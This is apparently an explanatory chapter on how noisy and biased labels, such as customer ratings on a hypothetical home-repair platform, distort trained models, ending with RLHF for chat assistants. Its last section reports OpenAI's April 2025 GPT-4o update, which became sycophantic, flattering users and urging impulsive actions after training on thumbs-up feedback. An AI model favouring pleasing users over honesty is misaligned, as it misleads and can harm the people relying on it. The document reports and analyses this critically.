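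| Kind of noise | The chance of a wrong label depends on | Cut-off at 0.5 | Ranking of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing about the job | Stays correct if ρ is below one half | Stays correct if ρ is below one half |
| Class-dependent | The true outcome | Moves, unless ρ₁ = ρ₀ | Stays correct if ρ₁ + ρ₀ is below 1 |
| Instance-dependent | The features, and often the outcome too | Can move by different amounts for different jobs | Can break |

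*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) points out that online workers' careless mistakes are close to uniform noise, while their errors on examples that people find hard are instance-dependent.

Under uniform noise, ρ₁ and ρ₀ both equal the same ρ for every job. Subtracting one half from each side of the formula then gives

η̃(*x*) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(*x*) − ½)

If ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so η̃ is above 0.5 exactly when η is. With ρ = 0.2, a job with a true chance of 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.74, and a job with a true chance of 0.3 gets 0.38. The predictions move towards 0.5 without crossing it, and their order stays the same.

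Even uniform noise does not average out completely. As in the earlier example of 1,000 rated jobs, it lowers the recorded share of good work when most work is good, and rating more jobs does not correct this. Cut-offs other than 0.5 also no longer select the same jobs as they would without noise. With ρ = 0.2, no prediction can exceed 0.8, so a platform that recommended only jobs with a predicted chance above 0.9 would recommend none.

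Under class-dependent noise, the labels for good and bad jobs have different error rates, but neither rate depends on the job's features. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues, 2013) showed how to adjust training for this kind of noise. On one artificial data set, its methods reached over 88 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

Without an adjustment, the 0.5 cut-off can become useless. In case (b) of the previous section, customers recorded 5 per cent of good jobs as bad (ρ₁ = 0.05) and 60 per cent of bad jobs as good (ρ₀ = 0.6), so the formula becomes η̃ = 0.35η + 0.6. Even a job that is certain to be bad gets a prediction of 0.6, so the model calls every job good. The right cut-off would be 0.775, the value of η̃ when η is 0.5, but engineers can calculate it only if they know both error rates.

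The ranking is still correct, because multiplying every number by 0.35 and adding 0.6 does not change their order. The order stays the same whenever ρ₁ + ρ₀ is less than 1. If the two rates total exactly 1, every job gets the same prediction, and if they total more than 1, the order reverses.

Under instance-dependent noise, the error rates differ between jobs, and so the ranking can break. Suppose customers record 5 per cent of good work as bad in every trade. They notice most bad plumbing and record only 10 per cent of it as good, but they record 80 per cent of bad wiring as good because it is behind a wall. For a plumbing job with a true chance of 0.8 and a wiring job with a true chance of 0.7, the predictions are:

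- plumbing: 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.78
- wiring: 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 0.905

The model rates the riskier job as safer. Moving the cut-off cannot fix this, because the two jobs would still be in the wrong order.

Some instance-dependent noise does less damage. Menon and colleagues prove that the 0.5 cut-off stays correct for a sufficiently flexible model if good and bad jobs with the same features are mislabelled at the same rate, and that rate is always below one half. Even then, the model can rank jobs in the wrong order. In one of their examples the error rate is half of η, which gives η̃ = η(1.5 − η). This rises until η reaches 0.75 and then falls, so a job with a 75 per cent chance of being good gets a prediction of 0.56, while a job with a 95 per cent chance gets only 0.52.

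They also show that the ranking survives if errors are most common in borderline cases and become rarer towards both extremes, provided that the error rates for good and bad cases are equal or differ in a restricted way. This may describe people sorting photographs, who mostly make mistakes on the difficult ones, but it does not describe customers judging the wiring, who misjudge even very bad work because they cannot see it.

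### A false gap between two groups of workers

The same formula shows how biased labels can create a difference between groups. Suppose the platform has two groups of workers, A and B, and the inspector would pass 80 per cent of the jobs in each. Customers record 95 per cent of group A's good jobs as good, but only 85 per cent of group B's. The reason could be prejudice, or group B might work in a district where customers are stricter. In both groups, customers record half of the bad jobs as good. The recorded shares of good work are:

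- group A: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86 per cent
- group B: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 78 per cent

The 8-point gap is entirely false. Fairness researchers call this *group-dependent* noise, according to *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting such labels.

With few ratings, an analyst would have reason to doubt the gap. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies from one sample to another, is

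√((0.86 × 0.14 + 0.78 × 0.22) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of jobs in each group. The table shows what happens as *n* grows, assuming that the analyst observes a gap of exactly 8 points each time.

| Jobs per group | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | −2.6 to 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 6.9 to 9.1 |

With 100 jobs per group, the interval includes zero, which is the true difference. With 10,000 per group, the false gap is almost 15 standard errors from zero, and the analyst would feel certain that group A does better work.

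Statisticians describe the accuracy of an estimate by adding the two kinds of error together:

expected squared error = (systematic error)² + (standard error)²

Collecting more data reduces only the standard error. With 100 jobs per group, the square root of this sum is about 9.7 points, and with 10,000 it is still 8.0.

A model trained on these labels applies the gap to individual workers. It predicts 0.45η + 0.5 for a job in group A and 0.35η + 0.5 for a job in group B. Suppose the platform offers a job only to workers with a predicted chance of success above 0.8. A worker in group A then needs a true chance of about 67 per cent, and a worker in group B needs about 86 per cent. Leaving the group out of the model's inputs may not prevent this, because other inputs can reveal it, as the proxies did in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments.

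### Why the test can hide the fault

Testing the model on held-back labels from the same customers will not reveal the false gap between the groups. In the test data, customers also rated 86 per cent of group A's work as good and 78 per cent of group B's, so the model's predictions look accurate for both.

Testing against the customers' labels can even rank a worse model above a better one. In case (b), 8,000 of the 10,000 jobs are good. A model that calls every job good matches 8,800 of the customers' labels, so it scores 88 per cent. A perfect model, which always gives the inspector's verdict, agrees with the customers on 7,600 good jobs and 800 bad ones, so it scores only 84 per cent. An engineer relying on this test would discard the perfect model and keep the one that never finds a bad repair. A larger test set would only make the engineer more confident in that choice. The perfect model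 would score higher if the noise were uniform and below one half, because Angluin and Laird's result applies to test labels too.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "biased ruler effect" in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They demonstrated it with models that mark out a region in photographs of faces. They shrank the labelled regions in a chosen share of the women's photographs and left the men's labels unchanged. They then scored the models by how much the predicted and labelled regions overlapped, and compared the scores for men and women.

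When the researchers increased the share of altered labels from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap between men and women appeared to narrow from 11.4 to 10.0 points, measured against labels with the same alterations. Measured against the original labels, the gap widened from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The researchers could make the second comparison only because they had added the errors themselves. A team with naturally biased labels would have seen only the apparent improvement in fairness.

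*GFLC* also cites earlier research on ten widely used public test sets, which found that an average of 3.4 per cent of their labels were wrong. This figure alone does not show whether the errors distort comparisons between models, because that depends on which examples are mislabelled.

### The evidence that large networks tolerate wrong labels

Neural networks, which are used for tasks such as image recognition, can learn well even when most of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised over 90 per cent of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. This suggests that a large network with enough data can learn despite random label errors.

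The result depends on the wrong labels being spread evenly. With ten digits to choose from, about 10 of the 100 random labels are correct by chance, so adding the one reliable label makes 11 correct labels out of 101. The other 90 are spread over the nine wrong digits, with about 10 for each. The correct digit is still the most common label by a small margin, and a large data set is enough to detect it. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, the networks needed more correctly labelled images as the noise increased, from about 2,000 when each came with 10 random labels to about 10,000 when each came with 50.

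Rolnick and colleagues also tried concentrating the wrong labels on particular digits, including those that networks most easily confuse with the right one. The networks again did well, as long as the correct label remained the most likely. The noise in all these tests was uniform or class-dependent, because the wrong label could depend on the correct digit "but not on the image itself". The errors in case (b) are class-dependent too, but customers record 60 per cent of bad jobs as good, so the correct label is not the most likely one for bad jobs.

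Some newer research has the same limit. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) explains mathematically why stopping training early helps when labels are noisy, but it covers only random noise and a small two-layer network. The experiments in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) include cat and dog pictures, with a fifth of the training labels chosen at random and both answers equally likely.

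Studies comparing kinds of label noise find that the kind matters as well as the amount. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), researchers trained a text classifier on 2,818 examples with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they chose the wrong labels at random, and by 7.4 points when they chose labels easily confused with the right ones. They trained the model only once under each condition, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. A simpler classifier trained on the same labels lost more in both cases, 6.9 and 10.1 points. This supports the view that better models tolerate noise better, though both models lost more accuracy from the easily confused labels than from the random ones.

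*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) compares two sources of instance-dependent noise in the labels of photographs showing ten kinds of animal and vehicle. In one version, unreliable classifiers labelled clear photographs. In the other, a group of classifiers labelled photographs that the researchers had degraded, for instance by lowering the contrast or adding speckle. In each version, nearly half of the labels were wrong. The researchers then trained new networks on the clear photographs with each set of labels.

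| Training method | Accuracy with labels from unreliable classifiers | Accuracy with labels from degraded photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 59.1–60.6% |
| Co-Teaching | 65.8% | 42.8–44.9% |

Co-Teaching, a method for training on noisy labels, uses two networks, each of which selects the examples with the easiest labels to fit and passes them to the other. It assumes that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. With the degraded photographs, many wrong labels fell into the same few categories. Speckle, for example, raised the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points. A network can easily learn such a regular mistake, so Co-Teaching may keep wrong labels and discard correct ones. When only 10 to 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, the two versions gave similar results.

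Methods designed for random label noise also failed in the face experiment. When Parikh and colleagues altered the labels of all the women's photographs, ordinary training produced a true gap of 21.0 points between men and women. Two standard methods for noisy labels produced gaps of 21.1 and 21.3 points.

A systematic error can do less harm than a random one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) concerns reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a chat assistant's answers. The judgements were grades of how much better one answer was than another. When the researchers shifted the grades in the training data consistently, the model's performance on clean data hardly changed, because it learned boundaries between the grades that compensated for the shift. Random errors did reduce its performance. Similarly, strict ratings on the home-repair platform would be easy to correct if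 every customer took off one star, but they are harder to correct when only some workers have strict customers and nobody knows which workers those are.

*Label Noise* (2024) also gives a theoretical argument for training on noisy labels as they are. It proves that, under instance-dependent noise, ignoring the noise is nearly "minimax optimal", meaning that no other method has a much better worst-case guarantee. But this only compares methods, and even the best one may perform poorly if customers' errors hide the true pattern.

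A few correct labels can help more than many additional noisy ones. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) analyses training with a large noisy data set and a small set of audited, correctly labelled examples. Under instance-dependent noise, the error rate varies from example to example, and only the audited set can be used to estimate how, so the size of that set limits the model's accuracy. On the platform, inspecting some of the wiring would show how often customers miss a fault, but collecting another million ratings could not.

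## Customer ratings under outside influence

Customers rarely rate a plumber's repair on the workmanship alone. Seeing his earlier ratings, paying an unusually low price or realising that a low score will lose him work can each push a customer's rating in a predictable direction. Researchers have measured several of these effects.

### Earlier ratings on display

Many platforms show a worker's past scores to the next customer. If a plumber with high ratings then gets more high ratings, the displayed scores may have influenced his customers, or he may simply be good. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor separated these explanations in an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly raised the initial ratings of some comments, lowered those of others and left the rest alone. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT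 News.

The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to vote for an artificially boosted comment than for an untouched one, and the boosted comments ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. An artificial penalty had no such lasting effect, because other readers responded with enough extra positive votes to cancel out the extra negative votes it attracted.

A boost could raise the final rating by attracting more generous voters or by changing how people vote. The researchers could examine this because the same users voted repeatedly and could also abstain (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). They found little evidence that the boost attracted a different kind of voter, but the proportion of positive votes changed within the same groups of users. At least part of the effect is therefore measurement bias rather than sampling bias.

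The size of the effect may not carry over to home repairs. Even on this site, readers followed earlier votes on politics and business but not on economics or IT. A customer who can see that a tap still drips also has firmer evidence than someone judging a comment.

Where customers do follow earlier ratings, their errors are no longer independent, which removes one of the conditions for errors to average out. Suppose that the error in a single rating has variance σ², and that the errors in any two of a plumber's ratings have correlation *r*. The variance of his average over *n* ratings is then

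(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This shrinks towards zero as ratings accumulate if *r* is zero. But if *r* is only 0.05, a thousand ratings are about as informative as 20 independent ones, and a million are barely more informative than a thousand. A plumber whose first customer was unusually generous could keep some of the benefit for years.

### Low prices and rewards

Sellers can influence ratings too, most simply by charging less. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical model of a newcomer competing with an established firm, assumes that customers rate value for money. Let *q* be what the service is worth to the customer, *p* its price, and *e* the effort of leaving a rating, all in the same units. The customer leaves

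- a positive rating if *q* − *p* is at least *e*
- a negative rating if *p* − *q* is at least *e*
- no rating otherwise.

If one plumber charges $120 for an excellent repair worth $150 to the customer, and another charges $60 for a mediocre repair worth $90, both leave the customer $30 better off. Both therefore earn a positive rating from anyone who values the effort of rating at $30 or less. Later customers don't know what earlier ones paid, so they cannot tell the two plumbers apart. A poor newcomer can therefore charge little at first, collect good ratings and then raise his prices. This also hurts good newcomers, because a good rating no longer distinguishes them.

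The model predicts that making ratings easier to leave can make them less informative. Amazon, for example, replaced a requirement to write a review with a one-click rating. This brings in more ratings, but it also increases the reward for an opening discount, because more of the pleased customers will leave a rating. The prediction assumes that customers rate value for money. *Harvesting Ratings* supports this assumption by citing several studies in which lower prices led to better ratings. The home-repair platform stores the price of each job, so it could reduce the problem by comparing jobs at similar prices.

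A seller can also pay for feedback. Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, sold identical USB drives on eBay from two accounts. They offered some buyers $1 or $2 for honest feedback, whether positive or negative, and offered others nothing. They posted some drives immediately and deliberately waited two weeks before posting others, so they knew which buyers had received poor service. After fast delivery all the feedback was positive, with or without a reward. The results after slow delivery were:

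| Reward | Buyers | Left feedback | Positive | Neutral or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 5 |
| $1 | 16 | 12 | 9 (75%) | 3 |
| $2 | 15 | 11 | 10 (91%) | 1 |

Ratings of the same slow service were more favourable when the reward was larger. Each row has so few ratings that chance could produce this pattern, but it fits the researchers' suspicion that a reward works partly as a bribe. In the published version of the study, Cabral and Li (2015) interpret the buyers' behaviour as reciprocity, the tendency to return good or bad treatment in kind.

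Cabral and Li also describe a reward scheme that Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, introduced in 2012. Sellers could pay for reviews that Taobao's software judged informative, whether or not they were favourable. One aim was to reduce the number of automatic ratings. If a seller left feedback and the buyer did not, Taobao recorded a positive rating on the buyer's behalf, like the hypothetical platform in case (c) that stores silence as "good".

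In the United States, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans fake reviews. It also prohibits businesses from offering incentives for reviews on condition that they express a particular sentiment, and from using certain threats to suppress negative reviews. A reward for any honest review, like the one on eBay, does not break the ban on buying a particular sentiment, but the eBay results suggest that it may still bias the ratings.

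### Reluctance to harm a worker

Some customers give a worker a higher score than they think he deserves because they know a low one will hurt him. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online market where clients hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. From early 2007 to May 2016, the average public score rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Average scores also rose in four other marketplaces for which the researchers had data.

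Better work could explain such a rise, so the researchers looked for other evidence of what clients thought. For a time the site had also asked clients privately whether they would hire the same person again. About 15 per cent answered "definitely not" or "probably not", but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4 per cent publicly gave four stars or more. Clients almost never gave a low public rating after answering favourably in private. When the site later collected private scores as numbers, these fell over nine months while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

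For a longer comparison, the researchers trained a model on early written comments to predict the number of stars from the wording, then applied it to later comments. Its predictions estimate the scores that clients would have given if they had kept to the early standards. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.61, about two-thirds of the 0.90 rise, to lower standards. If the comments also became kinder, lower standards account for a larger share of the rise. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

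Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation by comparing what a client gains and loses from an honest bad score. She gets some satisfaction *b* from telling the truth. The score also reduces the worker's future pay by an amount Δ*w*, and she bears a fraction *c* of that loss, through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. She will give a good score instead if

*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

Suppose a dissatisfied customer values honesty at $2, a bad score would cost the worker $50, and she feels 5 per cent of his loss. Giving the bad score would then cost her $2.50, more than honesty is worth to her, so she gives a good one. Someone reviewing a film has little reason to feel such a cost, which may be why film ratings are more spread out than ratings of workers.

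The researchers also argue that inflation is self-reinforcing. As low scores become rarer, each one does more harm, so clients become even less willing to give them. Their basic mathematical model does not capture this effect because it has only two scores. Four stars can change from praise into a warning only on a scale with intermediate scores. In the two-score model, the penalty for a bad score shrinks when fewer clients are honest, because a good score is then weaker evidence that the worker is good. If half the workers produce good output 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time, the penalty is 0.36 of the value of a good job when every client is honest, and 0.18 when none is.

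In March 2015 the site began to publish averages of clients' private scores, updating each worker's average only after five new scores so that the worker could not tell who had given which. Scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Across about 900,000 jobs, the gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. Fear of retaliation is an unlikely reason, because the scores were nearly anonymous. The researchers conclude that many clients did not want to hurt the worker, but add that workers may have begun telling clients how much the scores mattered.

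Rating inflation changes what a label means from one year to the next. If the home-repair platform trained its model on ten years of ratings, a plumber who did most of his work in the early years would have worse labels than an equally good newcomer. The engineers could include the year as an input, but the model still could not separate the effect of falling standards from that of improving work. Once most customers give the top score, the engineers also cannot recover differences in quality that those customers did not record.

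### Badges that raise expectations

Platforms often give their best workers a badge, which can lower the ratings they receive afterwards. Meister and Reinholtz (2025), in *Quality Certifications Influence User-Generated Ratings*, analysed more than 1.5 million ratings from the home-rental site Airbnb and found that its "Superhost" badge led to lower ratings. As one check, they compared Airbnb ratings with ratings of the same properties on Vrbo, a competing site. This rules out differences between properties as the explanation, though the two sites may attract different guests.

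Guests' expectations are the likely cause. In earlier work, Meister and Reinholtz (2022) argued in *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not* that people rate a product relative to what they expected of it. A guest who books with a Superhost expects more, and so can give the same stay fewer stars. Later customers do not seem to allow for this. In three experiments, the researchers found that a badge could make people less likely to choose a property, because the lower ratings put them off more than the badge attracted them.

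On the home-repair platform, a customer might give four stars to a neat repair by a plumber with a "Top Plumber" badge and five stars to the same repair by a plumber without one. With the cut-off at five stars, the first repair is labelled "not good". If the model receives the badge as an input, it could learn to associate the badge with worse work.

Removing badges to protect the ratings could increase discrimination. *Market Design Choices, Racial Discrimination, and Equitable Microentrepreneurship in Digital Marketplaces* compares Airbnb hosts on either side of the threshold for Superhost status. Black hosts benefited 1.5 times as much from the badge as other hosts, which suggests that it reduced discrimination by guests.

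### Prejudice and the number of stars

Customers' prejudices can lower the ratings of a whole group of workers. *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* (Brookings) describes evidence from an American restaurant chain that customers may discriminate by race and gender. *Study Shows How Evaluators' Gender Biases Can Be Reduced* (Women in Academia Report, 2021) describes an analysis by Tristan Botelho and Marina Gertsberg of 1.6 million Yelp reviews of more than 50,000 restaurants. Female servers were more likely than male servers to get one star and less likely to get five. The gap narrowed among reviewers after Yelp gave them "Elite" status, which suggests that at least part of it came from the reviewers rather than the service.

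The most detailed evidence comes from the home-services platform that Botelho, Jun and colleagues studied, where changing the rating scale removed a racial gap. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the data covered 100,759 jobs in the United States and Canada. Under the five-star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub adds in *When star ratings turn sour* that white workers received the top mark 86.9 per cent of the time and non-white workers 83.4 per cent.

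These small differences affected pay because the platform used a worker's average rating to set his share of the revenue from later jobs. A drop of a few hundredths of a star could move him into a lower pay bracket, and as a result non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

The platform replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down answer to a single question, whether the customer would use the contractor again. It did not announce the change beforehand, so customers could not react in advance. Under the new system, white workers received positive ratings 95.9 per cent of the time and non-white workers 95.4 per cent. Among workers who joined after the switch, the researchers found no racial difference in earnings for the same job.

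The original gap in the field data might have come from differences in the work rather than prejudice, so the researchers ran online experiments in which participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers. They also measured participants' "modern racist beliefs", which they define as a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. On the five-star scale, participants who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. These beliefs affected ratings less when participants could choose only thumbs up or thumbs down.

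The switch may have made customers judge workers more equally, or it may have left them no way to record a small difference. Arithmetic shows that the second explanation could account for the field result. The table below uses the reported shares of five-star ratings and an invented split of the remaining ratings.

| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars (reported) | 86.9% | 83.4% |
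| Four stars (invented) | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| Three stars or fewer (invented) | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Four or five stars together | 95.9% | 95.4% |

If everyone who would have given four or five stars gives a thumbs up instead, the gap falls from 3.5 points to 0.5, as reported, even if customers' opinions don't change. A customer who would have taken one star off a non-white worker's rating despite good work can no longer do so.

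*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* describes an experiment in which some participants used the five-star scale with an added instruction to consider only whether the performance was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racist beliefs, those who received the instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who did not. They could still give four stars, so having fewer options does not explain the improvement. Katherine DeCelles, one of the researchers, told the Erb Institute for *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings* that she considered this the most interesting discovery. It supports the researchers' theory that prejudice affects ratings more when the distinctions between degrees of "good" are vague. However, the participants may have kept their private impressions and stopped reporting them, which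 would produce the same ratings.

Which of these happened hardly matters for a worker's pay, since the recorded gap disappears either way. A model trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would also have less of a racial gap to learn. But it would lose real differences between adequate and excellent work, and rare failures would be hard to detect. If 5 per cent of ratings are thumbs down, an average plumber with 40 ratings has about two of them, and one who fails twice as often has about four. An average plumber would get four or more by chance about one time in seven.

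Botelho and colleagues reply that most customers already gave five stars, so the five-star scale offered little precision. Where a platform needs more detail, they suggest asking several specific questions, each with two possible answers. The home-repair platform could ask whether the plumber arrived on time, whether the bill matched the quote and whether the tap has stopped dripping. Separate questions would also keep annoyance about the bill out of the answer about the repair.

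Other platforms show that a scale with many points does not guarantee detailed ratings. According to *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?*, Airbnb's nine-step scale has almost become a choice between five stars for "acceptable" and anything lower for "not good enough". Ratings of American hotels on booking.com are more spread out. *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* found an average of only 3.8 stars for hotels on TripAdvisor, which uses the same five-star scale as Airbnb. But TripAdvisor's ratings of holiday homes looked much more like Airbnb's. Guests may be more reluctant to criticise an individual host than a hotel, as Filippas and colleagues' theory would predict.

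### From a distorted rating to the next job

A model trained on ratings can affect which ratings it receives later. On the home-repair platform, the process would work like this:

1. A customer gives a sound repair four stars, perhaps because of prejudice or a high bill.
2. The engineers' cut-off turns the four stars into the label "not good".
3. The model learns to predict more "not good" labels for this plumber and for workers with similar recorded facts.
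4. The platform lists workers in order of their predicted quality, so these plumbers appear lower down.
5. New customers mostly choose from the top of the list, and the lower-ranked plumbers get fewer jobs.
6. The engineers retrain the model on the new ratings, most of which now concern the plumbers it had ranked highest.

Suppose an inspector would pass 80 per cent of the jobs done by each of two plumbers, Lee and Marsh. Because customers are biased, they label 86 per cent of Lee's jobs "good" and 78 per cent of Marsh's. Each plumber does 50 jobs in the first month. The platform then puts Lee first, and he gets 80 of the 100 jobs each month. After a year, Lee has done 930 jobs and Marsh 270.

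The recorded rates are still about 86 and 78 per cent. The loop has given Lee more than three times as much work without widening the false gap in ratings. It can still widen the gap in predictions if the model also uses the number of completed jobs as a sign of experience, because that number now partly reflects the earlier ranking. If customers follow the displayed ratings, Lee's labels may improve further. A badge for Lee could lower them again, so the influences do not all reinforce one another.

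Even random errors can become lasting in this way. Suppose every customer labels the work correctly, and the platform stops offering jobs to any newcomer with fewer than three good labels in his first five jobs. A plumber who does good work 80 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of falling below this limit through bad luck. If he does, he gets no more jobs, so no later ratings can correct the impression. A poor plumber who starts with a lucky run keeps working, and his later ratings show that his work is poor. The errors that remain therefore tend to be those that make workers look worse than they are.

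Testing on new ratings would not reveal much of this, because the ratings for Lee and Marsh continue to match the predictions and the unlucky newcomers have no new ratings to test. The platform could learn more by offering some jobs at random to workers the model ranks low, although customers might then get worse plumbers.

### What ratings still predict

Biased ratings can still carry useful information. Cabral and Li's eBay experiment provides a direct check, because the sellers controlled the delivery speed. None of the 72 buyers who left feedback after fast delivery gave a neutral or negative rating, compared with 9 of 35 after slow delivery. A neutral or negative rating was therefore a reliable sign of slow delivery, although most of the feedback from buyers who waited two extra weeks was still positive.

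The private answers that Filippas and colleagues analysed show a similar imbalance. Their figures imply that about nine in ten public scores of 3.75 or lower came from clients who privately said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again. High scores were weaker evidence, because about a quarter of the clients who gave those private answers still gave a public score above 4.75. Even so, a score above 4.75 was some evidence of a satisfied client, since dissatisfied clients gave only about 5 per cent of such scores but made up 15 per cent of all clients.

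This is close to class-dependent noise, so the ratings can still rank workers correctly if clients are equally lenient with everyone. Prejudiced clients are more lenient with some workers than with others, so their ratings may rank workers incorrectly.

Biased ratings can still be informative when many are combined. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, built a model of buyers who learn about a seller from earlier ratings and their own experience, and fitted it to eBay data. They calculated that buyers soon have more than a 95 per cent chance of telling a high-quality seller from a low-quality one. They also found that a negative rating for a seller with a good record made later buyers more likely to leave ratings, especially if their own experience had been bad. This effect partly counteracts buyers' reluctance to complain. However, the 95 per cent figure depends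 on the model's division of sellers into two types, which no outside inspector checked.

Coles, Jaffe and colleagues (2026) caution in *Quality Externalities*, a paper hosted by Airbnb, that even the best ratings have no clear relationship to the full value a good seller brings to a platform. The evidence in favour of ratings also concerns things buyers can judge for themselves, such as a late parcel or their own satisfaction. It does not show that a home-repair customer's five-star rating would predict an inspector's assessment of the wiring behind her wall.

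## User feedback as a training target for chat assistants

When the home-repair platform trains a model on biased ratings, the model's predictions become biased, but the repairs stay the same. With a chat assistant, the developer trains it to produce answers that score well, so bias in the feedback changes the answers themselves. If users tend to reward flattery, training makes the assistant more flattering.

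### How feedback changes an assistant

The language model behind a chat assistant can give many different answers to the same prompt, some more probable than others. Developers use feedback to change these probabilities, in a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People judge answers. A user may click thumbs up or thumbs down under a single answer, or someone may compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, which produces a *preference label*.
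2. The developer trains a *reward model* on these judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer, and outputs a number called the reward.
3. The assistant writes answers to many prompts and the reward model scores them. The training software then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The developer needs a reward model because training involves far more answers than people could judge.

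A reward model for thumbs can simply estimate the probability that a user will click thumbs up. For preference labels, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the preference labels as closely as possible. The same formula, rearranged, gives the lead that corresponds to a winning share *P*:

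*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation ignores why people preferred an answer. A clearer answer and a more flattering one get the same score if they win equally often against the same rivals.

When developers train the assistant against these scores, they usually limit how far it can move from its starting point. The training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting assistant

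The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. A larger β (beta) penalises change less, so the assistant moves further towards high-scoring answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers favoured pleasing users over honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

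By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the assistant receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

According to the longer account, OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

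As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the correction leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training makes the assistant more flattering even though neither signal has changed.

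OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal alone, so the episode is weaker evidence of that effect than a controlled experiment would be.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release gave good results but did not include one for sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update. These users seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the training. As with the altered labels in Parikh and colleagues' face experiment, a bias shared by the training data and the test was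 unlikely to show up.

Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none had explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. In the shorter account, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

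### Why Meta stopped short of optimising for thumbs

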